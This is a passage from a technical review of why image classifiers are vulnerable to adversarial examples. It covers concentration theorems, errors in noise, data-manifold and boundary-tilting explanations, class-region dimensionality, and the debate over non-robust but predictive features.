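*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) derived most of the earlier bounds from one condition on each class, a transportation-cost inequality. The inequality uses the difference between the class's distribution and another distribution to limit how far probability must move to turn one into the other. Normal distributions, uniform distributions on spheres and smooth transformations of normal distributions satisfy it. Robust accuracy falls rapidly once the ℓ2 budget exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\mu)}$, where $\sigma$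 is the noise level in the inequality and $\mu$ is the error rate on the class. For an error rate of 1%, this threshold is about $3\sigma$.

Dohmatob also gives an ℓ∞ version in which the critical budget is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, but this version cannot hold in general. Suppose the data are normal and a classifier errs only where the first coordinate is below $-2.33\sigma$. For half of all points, the attacker has to lower that coordinate by at least $2.33\sigma$, however many others there are. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved that such half-spaces are the slowest-growing sets in the ℓ∞ norm. If CIFAR-10's colour values were independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 0.25, a classifier with a 5% error rate could have a robust error as low as 6.4% at the usual budget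 of 8/255.

### Theorems that apply even to perfect classifiers

Two other results do not require the classifier to make any errors. They assume instead that no class takes up more than half of the space, and they count any small change that alters the predicted label as adversarial.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth function $g$, the generator, produces images from a vector of $d$ independent standard normal variables. Let $L$ be the generator's Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which its output can change per unit of change in its input. The classes other than the image's own cover at least half of the generator's input space, so by the Gaussian bound most vectors have a vector of another class nearby. The generator stretches that distance by a factor of at most $L$. The share of images whose label changes within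 an ℓ2 distance $\eta$ is therefore at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)},$$

or 83% at $\eta = 2L$. After rescaling, the typical length of an image is about $\sqrt{d}$, so the change is relatively small if $d$ is large and $L$ is not. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree share many of these changes, which would help explain transfer.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, made no assumption about a generator. They assumed that the probability density of a class $c$ on the cube $[0,1]^n$ never exceeds a bound $U_c$, where $U_c = 1$ means that images of the class are uniformly random. If the classifier assigns the class at most half of the cube, then a random image from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance $\epsilon$ with probability at least

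$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

For uniformly random images this exceeds 99.9% at $\epsilon = 1$, but the guarantee weakens quickly when the data are less spread out. If each of the 3,072 colour values used only half of its range, $U_c$ would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing below a distance of about 18, not much less than the 22.6 between two random points in the cube. Such data may still be vulnerable, since uniform data in a smaller cube concentrate just as they do in the large one. A bound on the density alone is therefore a crude measure of spread. The formula also applies to the ℓ∞ norm, but at $\epsilon = 8/255$ it guarantees nothing, even for uniformly random images.

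A changed image in these two theorems may really belong to the new class. In that case, it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, and the bound shows only that the classes lie close together.

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Does the classifier have to make errors? | Size of change that suffices for most inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | uniform on a sphere of radius 1 | yes | of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ in ℓ2 |
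| Mahloujifar and colleagues | any distribution that concentrates | yes | twice the distance $b$ |
| Dohmatob | transportation-cost inequality with noise level $\sigma$ | yes | a few times $\sigma$ in ℓ2 |
| Fawzi and colleagues | smooth generator with normal input | no | a few times $L$ |
| Shafahi and colleagues | bounded density on a sphere or cube | no | under 1 in ℓ2 on the cube if uniform, more as $U_c$ grows |

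### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made noisy copies of one image by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. The distribution of natural images is unknown, but these copies follow a normal distribution exactly, so the Gaussian bound applies to any network. If the network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the copies, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 1% errors, this distance is 0.23, while a typical copy is 5.54 from the original image.

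The bound applies to the noisy copies. For the original image, the distance to the nearest error equals $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ only if the decision boundary is flat. To test this, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of each test image's noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance they found was close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction, with errors farther away than predicted.

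An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246 from the original photograph, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so a single flat boundary does not describe all the errors around the photograph.

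Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as one should expect from the networks' performance in noise. This does not explain the errors in noise, which are hard to remove. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with added noise ($\sigma = 0.15$) classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. In one exception to the link between noise and adversarial changes, an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small adversarial changes better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise.

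A network can also pass a noise test and still be vulnerable. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial examples for about 90% of test images. They tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. At least one of these fooled the network on 2.6% of the images when the random changes were up to five times as long as the adversarial change, and on 40.6% when they were up to ten times as long. For a standard ImageNet network, the share at up to ten times the length was 2.5%.

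Random tests miss so much because random changes mostly cancel out, as they do in a weighted sum. To cross a flat boundary in $n$ dimensions, noise $k$ times as long as the adversarial change must deviate by $\sqrt{n}/k$ standard deviations in one particular direction. For CIFAR-10 and $k = 10$, that is 5.5 standard deviations, which happens in roughly one draw in 70 million. The tested networks failed more often than this, so their boundaries were not simply flat. In Ford and colleagues' example with a 1% error rate, the noise was 24 times as long as the distance to the nearest error.

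Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images makes networks moderately more robust to attacks, but Sutton and colleagues found little benefit and a large loss of accuracy.

### Whether real images concentrate

The inevitability theorems matter for image classifiers only if natural images concentrate strongly. Gilmer and colleagues made a first check of this on MNIST. They chose a half-space containing the 1% of digits that lay farthest along the direction in which the digits vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this half-space was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3, about a fifth as far, so concentration in MNIST did not force the network's errors to be that close.

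Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this into a general method. They searched for a set that contains a given share of the images and grows as little as possible when enlarged by the attacker's budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, they covered dense clusters of training images with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as the error set, and measured its growth on test images. Apart from sampling error, any set found this way gives an upper bound on the robust error that concentration makes unavoidable, and a better search can only lower that bound.

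On CIFAR-10, they looked for a set containing about 13% of images, to match the standard error of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best set they found grew to 29.21% of test images, while attacks fooled the network on 52.96%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the set grew to 8.28% and the corresponding network's robust error was 10.70%, so concentration could still have accounted for most of that network's failures.

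A set containing 5.14% of CIFAR-10 test images grew to only 5.83% when expanded to include every image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.49. If the colour values were independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 0.25, every set of that size would grow to at least 63%. Sets of real images can grow much less because neighbouring pixels vary together, so the data spread widely in a few directions. An error set at the far end of one of these directions is far from most images.

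Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces and found sets that grow even less. This raised the estimate of the robust accuracy that concentration permits on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 82% to above 93%. The top network on RobustBench reaches 73.71% and an ordinary one 0%, so concentration accounts for little of the vulnerability at this perturbation size. Fawzi and colleagues' bound leaves a similar gap. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, it guarantees that changes of at most 10% of an image's length alter the label of a quarter of the images. Changes of 0.02% were enough for an ordinary network, and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one.

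These measurements show that error sets with little growth exist, but not that any training method could produce a classifier that errs only there. A classifier is unlikely to make its mistakes in a half-space at the edge of the data. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore also requires the labels in the error set to be uncertain.

Other theorems give conditions under which adversarial examples can be avoided. In *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable* (2023), Pal, Sulam and Vidal studied classes that keep nearly all their probability in a very small part of the input space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises such work as showing that adversarial examples are not inevitable if the classes are sufficiently localised. In the simplest case, each class occupies a small region, and the regions lie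 more than twice the budget apart, as the images in standard datasets appear to. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest region is then accurate and robust. This does not contradict Gilmer and colleagues' theorem, because their two spheres have no volume and a robust classifier for them exists, but a classifier that makes even a few errors on them is still vulnerable.

### Human vision as a counterexample

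A theorem about every classifier also applies to people, who recognise objects in photographs and are not usually fooled by the changes that fool networks. Fawzi and colleagues noted that, by their result, if a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input produced natural images, tiny changes would alter what people see in most of them. So if human vision is robust to such changes, natural images do not come from a generator of that kind.

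This is a good argument against the claim that no classifier of natural images can withstand imperceptible changes, but it is weaker evidence of how robust a classifier could be. Fawzi and colleagues assumed human robustness without testing it, and nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system to attack it as thoroughly as a network. Their bounds for generators with 100 inputs are also loose enough to be compatible with robust human vision.

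In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 dimensions. In a 20-dimensional normal distribution, the typical length of a point is $4.5\sigma$, so the $2.33\sigma$ change that brings half of all points to an error is about half that length, which is no longer small. By contrast, the inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues proposed that this spread is why every image lies close to every class, which would make the cause of adversarial examples a property of the network and not of the images.

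Across 18 networks, those whose classes spread over fewer dimensions had higher robust accuracy. This correlation fits the proposal but does not establish which causes the other. The simplified model used to illustrate the proposal represents a class as an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid gains dimensions, its distance from a random point falls from about 22 to 7. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74 in Euclidean distance, so the number of dimensions alone does not explain why such small changes succeed.

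## Data manifolds and the shape of decision boundaries

The concentration theorems bound a classifier's robustness in terms of its error rate on natural inputs. But an adversarial example may lie where natural inputs never occur, and errors there do not add to the standard error rate. Other explanations therefore concern the space around the data. They are based on the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a thin and possibly curved region with far fewer dimensions than the input space.

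### What the data leave open

Training lowers the loss at the training inputs, and standard accuracy depends on the labels at the test inputs. If both sets of inputs lie in a thin region, neither training nor standard accuracy directly constrains what the classifier does outside it.

Take inputs with two coordinates, and suppose that every data point lies on the horizontal axis, at $(x_1, 0)$, and that its correct label is the sign of $x_1$. A linear classifier with the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ gives such a point the score $w_1x_1$, whatever $w_2$ is. The point's distance from the decision boundary, however, is

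$$\frac{|w_1x_1|}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}.$$

With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, the boundary is vertical, and the point at $x_1 = 1$ is a distance of 1 from it. With $w_2 = 100$, the boundary makes an angle of only about 0.6° with the $x_1$ axis, and the same point is 0.01 from the boundary. Both classifiers label every data point correctly and have the same training loss.

Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, although they do not lie exactly in a flat region. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) models each class as its own low-dimensional manifold.

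### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin measured a linear classifier's tilt relative to the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. An attacker has to move one class's average image halfway to the other's to fool the nearest-centroid classifier. The step needed to fool the tilted classifier shrinks towards zero as the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors approaches 90°.

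They then calculated how much a tilt changes the predictions. Suppose the data are normally distributed, with variance $v$ across the original boundary and a much smaller variance $v_z$ in the direction of the tilt. Increasing the tilt from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the predicted label for a share

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

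of the data. If $v_z$ is a millionth of $v$, a change from 9° to 81° affects only 0.2% of labels, yet it brings a typical point about six times closer to the boundary.

Tanay and Griffin attributed strong tilting to overfitting. In their example with black and white half-images, they replaced 5% of the training images with pure noise. A linear classifier with no penalty on large weights fitted all of these images, but its weights were 87° away from those of the nearest-centroid classifier, and faint, noise-like changes fooled it. With a suitable penalty, the angle was 3°. When they gradually weakened the penalty on the MNIST 3s and 7s, the angle grew from 4° to 83°, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate angle.

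They conjectured that something similar happens in deep networks but did not know how to penalise it there. Even in a linear classifier, the penalty worked only on raw pixels. When they first rescaled the images to have equal variance in every direction, the classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but its boundary lay about $10^{-18}$ from the images.

Because low-variance directions may also help with classification, *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) distinguishes on-manifold from off-manifold directions by variance rather than usefulness. It links vulnerability to classes that are hard to separate on the manifold. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along low-variance directions.

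### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposed a related model for nonlinear networks. In this model, images of cats and planes are like points scattered over a flat sheet halfway up a box. In the paper's simulations, the decision boundary was a nearly horizontal surface close to the whole sheet, rather than an upright wall winding between the clusters. Shallow dimples took the boundary just below the points of one class and just above those of the other, so a short vertical step from any point crosses it.

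In the dimpled manifold model, training first pulls the decision boundary towards the data manifold (clinging) and then bends it around the examples (dimpling). A steep slope in the network's output perpendicular to the manifold makes the second phase easier, because shallow dimples are then enough to give the right labels. Under this model, adversarial changes should be tiny and look like noise, since they point away from the manifold and not towards images of another class. Adversarial training should also deepen the dimples, which requires sharper bends and could reduce standard accuracy.

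Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to a deep network's decision boundary during training. The distance fell in the first few epochs (passes through the training set) and then fluctuated, as their dimpled manifold model predicts. But it was already small at the start, as the theorems about random weights would suggest.

They also compared attacks on and off the manifold, which they approximated with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. They ran PGD in three versions: unrestricted, only along the manifold, and only perpendicular to it. The perpendicular attack had to go just 1% to 3% further than the unrestricted one, but the attack along the manifold had to go several times as far.

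| Dataset | Manifold dimensions / input dimensions | Length of on-manifold attack relative to unrestricted | Expected for a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The last column gives a baseline for a network that is nearly linear around the image and whose gradient is unrelated to the manifold. In that case, the gradient's component along a $k$-dimensional manifold in $n$ dimensions has $k/n$ of the gradient's squared length, so an attack along the manifold must go $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as far as an unrestricted one. Only on CIFAR-10 did the on-manifold attack have to go further than this baseline. Attacks therefore leave the manifold largely because almost every direction leads off it, and the measurements are weak evidence that training creates especially steep slopes perpendicular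 to it.

Shamir and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples may transfer between networks because of the shared image manifold, but they left the question open. Another difficulty is that the autoencoder only approximates the manifold. Koulakis and Seibold note in *The data manifold under the microscope* that researchers can estimate the geometry of real datasets only coarsely.

### Attacks on a manifold that is known exactly

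Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this difficulty by generating their own 60 × 60 images of curves. The task is to tell whether a curve crosses itself. Each curve is defined by a short code, from which a program computes both the image and the correct label. An attacker who changes the code therefore stays on the manifold, and the program can check whether the correct label has changed.

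They trained a standard convolutional network on 66 million pictures without repeating any, and it classified 98.75% of test pictures correctly. Pixel changes with an ℓ2 length of 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. Attacks on the code were much weaker. Across nine budgets, they never reduced accuracy below 94.8%, and the misclassified curves tended to be ones that really were close to the other class. Larger changes to the code more often altered the correct label, and the new pictures could be easier to classify.

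This is strong evidence that off-manifold changes caused nearly all of this network's vulnerability. It also counts against overfitting as a general cause, because the network never saw a training picture twice. Training with random pixel noise, which spread the data into the space around the manifold, removed over 90% of the pixel attack's effect. The same method had much less effect on CIFAR-10 in experiments by Ford and colleagues and by Sutton and colleagues, perhaps because those experiments used far fewer images.

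In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found adversarial examples on the data manifold, both in synthetic data with a known manifold and in images of letters, clothing and faces with manifolds learned by generative networks. Ordinary attacks produced examples off the manifold, but searching along it also produced adversarial examples. They equated these on-manifold examples with generalization errors, because each is an input that could have come from the data and that the network gets wrong. Training on such examples improved standard accuracy. They found no necessary conflict between robustness to ordinary attacks and generalization, so they argued that a model can be both robust and accurate.

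Salvatore and colleagues cite this result as proof that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial vulnerability. They are right, but in the curve experiment the on-manifold attack lowered the network's accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, compared with 86 for the pixel attack.

### Why training leaves steep slopes off the manifold

Melamed and colleagues proved that gradient training can leave a network sensitive to directions in which the data do not vary. They start from the random two-layer ReLU network of Bubeck and colleagues, with $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden neurons, and train only the neurons' weight vectors $w_i$. The output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt m$. All the data lie in a linear subspace $P$, leaving $\ell$ perpendicular dimensions.

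1. A gradient step changes $w_i$ by a weighted sum of training inputs. These all lie in $P$, so the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$ keeps its random starting value.
2. With the usual starting variance of $1/d$ per weight, this leftover part has a length of about $\sqrt{\ell/d}$.
3. At a data point where $k$ neurons are active, the gradient perpendicular to $P$ is the sum of their leftover parts, each multiplied by its $u_i$. The signs are random, so the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{k\ell/(md)}$.

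The theorem guarantees at least $1/\sqrt{2}$ of this length with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in a 216-dimensional subspace and half of the neurons were active, the typical length would be about 0.68. Adding more training examples in $P$ does not change the leftover weights.

A large gradient alone does not guarantee an adversarial example, so a second theorem constructs one. It gives a single direction, perpendicular to the data, in which a long enough step flips the label of any data point. The necessary length depends on the network's output at that point. Training tends to keep this output small for the points closest to the boundary, because the loss is nearly flat once an example has a fairly high score. But the proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight hidden neurons in the CIFAR-10 example. Melamed and colleagues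 regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged images by copying pixels, deep networks became more vulnerable. The theorem helps explain why, since copied pixels always vary together and the enlarged images therefore lie in a subspace.

It also suggests two remedies. Reducing the variance of the starting weights from $1/d$ to $1/(2d^2)$ caps the perpendicular gradient at $1/\sqrt d$, so changing the label takes a step about as long as the image. An ℓ2 penalty on the weights shrinks the leftover parts exponentially, multiplying them by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data needed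 larger perturbations, but attacks within the data subspace were almost unaffected.

Networks for photographs are commonly trained with an ℓ2 penalty and are still vulnerable, so weights left over from initialization cannot be the whole cause. Real images vary a little in almost every direction, and a curved manifold points in different directions at different places, so training adjusts most weights. Melamed and colleagues list curved manifolds as an open problem.

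### How many dimensions a class region fills

Salvatore and colleagues link vulnerability to the number of dimensions over which a network's classes spread. They define a class region, which they call a "perceptual manifold", as the set of all inputs to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 for that class. To sample a region, they start from a uniform random noise image and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the region's dimension in two ways.

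The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the second-closest is at least twice as far away as the closest for a fraction $2^{-d}$ of samples, or one in eight when $d=3$ and about one in a million when $d=20$. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with $d$, so its values for networks are only lower bounds.

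| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of a CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class region, ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class region, most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Natural images of a scene type, 224 × 224 pixels | about 20 | about 45 |
| Region for a text prompt, CLIP, 224 × 224 pixels | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

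In CLIP, which matches images with text, the region for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, lower dimension correlated with higher robust accuracy on both measures. Regions with fewer dimensions were also further from random starting images. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

In Salvatore and colleagues' ellipsoid model, the expected squared distance from a random point in a $D$-dimensional cube to a $d$-dimensional class region is approximately

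$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left(0,\;\sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have a mean squared difference of 1/6, and each of the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid is flat contributes that much. The second term is the remaining distance if the point lies beyond the ellipsoid in its own dimensions.

### Whether the dimension is a cause

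Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to reduce the dimension of its class regions, so the correlation could arise in other ways. Both quantities may measure the same sensitivity. A network's output is continuous, so around every input with a probability above 0.9 there is a small ball of inputs that also exceed it. Every non-empty class region is therefore 3,072-dimensional, even in a robust network, and the participation ratio instead measures how widely the samples spread. The samples begin as uniform noise, and a million noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a fragile network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples stay almost as spread out as the noise.

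The 90% confidence threshold may also matter. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, so class regions defined by that threshold exclude many real images of the class. An attacker only needs the wrong class to score higher than the correct one, even if its confidence is below 90%. The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because a person would recognise many pictures of a cat that no camera would produce, including slightly noisy ones.

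Some results do not fit a simple causal account. One network reached a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 across classes, so some of its regions still filled almost the whole space. The ellipsoid model also predicts too much robustness when regions have few dimensions. If a region has 250 dimensions, its flat directions alone put a random point 21.7 away from it, over twelve times as far as an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can move an image. Yet the most robust networks fail on more than a quarter of test images at this budget.

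Changing the geometry during training would be a better test of whether it causes vulnerability. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, came close to this by training a network one layer at a time. At each layer, they set a target for the ratio of between-class to within-class distances, so that images of the same class formed compact groups. On MNIST and small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, the resulting networks resisted one-step attacks and random noise better than a conventionally trained network, and the deeper layers were the most robust. But this method controls how training images spread inside the network, not how much of the input space the network assigns to a class. One-step attacks can also miss adversarial examples that PGD or AutoAttack would find, so the gain in robustness is uncertain.

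## Non-robust but predictive features, and whether they explain every case

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the directions attackers exploit are relevant to the task, whereas the manifold explanations mostly treat them as irrelevant. In their account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. A network trained only for accuracy learns to rely on these patterns, and an attacker fools it by replacing the patterns of one class with those of another.

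### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues gave their definitions for two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to every image:

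$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training rewards features only for being useful, whether or not they are robust.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the linear case, where a feature measures an image's position along one direction. If the images have a standard deviation of $s$ in that direction, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of $\epsilon$ can lower the feature's correlation with the label by $\epsilon/s$. No correlation exceeds 1, so if $s$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, the feature is non-robust however well it predicts the label. Goh looked for useful, non-robust features among the principal directions of CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs. The fine-grained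 directions were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction was both useful and non-robust. Adding many of the weak features together did produce one that was both.

As Goh also pointed out, the definition has a flaw: it counts a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one as useful and non-robust, although the fragile part predicts nothing. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because under it every data distribution has non-robust features. The case for the theory therefore rests on experiments.

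### A training set with only robust features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network to filter them:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image $x$, they took another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent until the robust network's second-to-last layer responded to it almost as it did to $x$.
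3. They gave the altered image the label of $x$.
4. They trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set.

The random starting image is unrelated to the label, so only the patterns that the robust network uses should predict the label. The control experiment used the same procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training method and images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
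|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training on the altered images produced a moderately robust network, so the data must play some part in adversarial vulnerability. This network was still far less robust than the one used to filter the images.

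### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough by themselves to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to push every training image towards a target class, as judged by an ordinary network, and then replaced the true label with the target. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on clean images with their true labels.

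With random targets, the new network reached 63.3%, where guessing gives 10%. In a harder version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every picture of a cat had the label "deer". A network that learned from the visible content would label every clean cat a deer and score close to zero. The new network instead gave 43.7% of clean images their true label and only 16.2% the shifted one. It must have learned from the faint patterns that the attack had added, and real deer must have those patterns too. When the attack used an adversarially trained network, the new network gave 5.8% of clean images their true label and 65.5% the shifted one.

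The shifted labels also rule out Goh's mixtures as the explanation. An attack on a mixture would reverse its useless part and leave the robust part pointing to the original class, so a network that learned from the mixture would fail on clean images.

This account offers a simple reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a change that reverses those features will fool all of them, even networks trained on entirely different images. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images. The better an architecture did on the clean test set after this training, the more often adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Five architectures is a small sample, however, and superposition, in which a network stores more features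 than a layer has dimensions, could also explain transfer.

### The Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a solvable case that extends a toy distribution by Tsipras and colleagues. The two classes are normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same variances $\sigma_i^2$. If the coordinates are independent, the most accurate classifier gives coordinate $i$ the weight $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, so a coordinate that varies little gets a large weight.

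Suppose one coordinate has mean ±1, depending on the class, and standard deviation 1, while another has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second is the better predictor, with 97.7% accuracy alone against 84.1% for the first. The best classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40 and is right 98.7% of the time. However, its boundary is only 0.125 from each class's mean, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only the first coordinate. The geometry is the same as in boundary tilting, but here the tilt improves accuracy and would remain with unlimited data.

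For small budgets, robust training on this problem learns the same means but replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ with

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. The classifier then behaves as if the second coordinate were much noisier than it is. With $\lambda = 10$, the formula gives weights of about 0.84 and 0.85. The boundary moves out to 0.77 from each mean, and standard accuracy drops to about 86%.

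### Leakage and distillation

The online journal *Distill* invited comments on the paper and published them with replies in August 2019. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that no attempt at replication failed. Goh and Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, reproduced the experiment on mislabelled images with their own code.

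The first worry was that robust features might leak into the mislabelled images. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Random labels are uncorrelated with this feature, but the attack makes it slightly higher for images labelled "cat", and a network could learn to classify from that difference. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the randomly labelled images. It reached 23.5% on clean test images, a lower bound on the leakage. With the shifted labels, the same method gave 6.81%, below chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the shifted labels with this leakage in mind. A dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog after its feature moves from −1 to −0.9, so any robust feature the network learns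 lowers its test score. The 43.7% result with shifted labels is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% result with random labels.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the adversarial changes were not necessary. He trained a network for only two epochs, used it to label the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A second network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that both experiments are a form of distillation, in which a new network uses an earlier network's predictions, even the wrong ones, to recover what that network learned.

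Engstrom and colleagues accepted the description but rejected the objection. They argued that the features passed from one network to the other must predict real labels, because otherwise they would not help on clean images. They also pointed to adversarial images built by Nakkiran. The labels of these images agree equally well with the first network's predictions, but the second network learns almost nothing from them. This is a good answer, because it shows that agreement with another network's predictions is not sufficient for learning.

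### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran's attack pushes an image towards a wrong class for one network while keeping ten other networks, trained from different random starts, on the correct class. At each step it lowers

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

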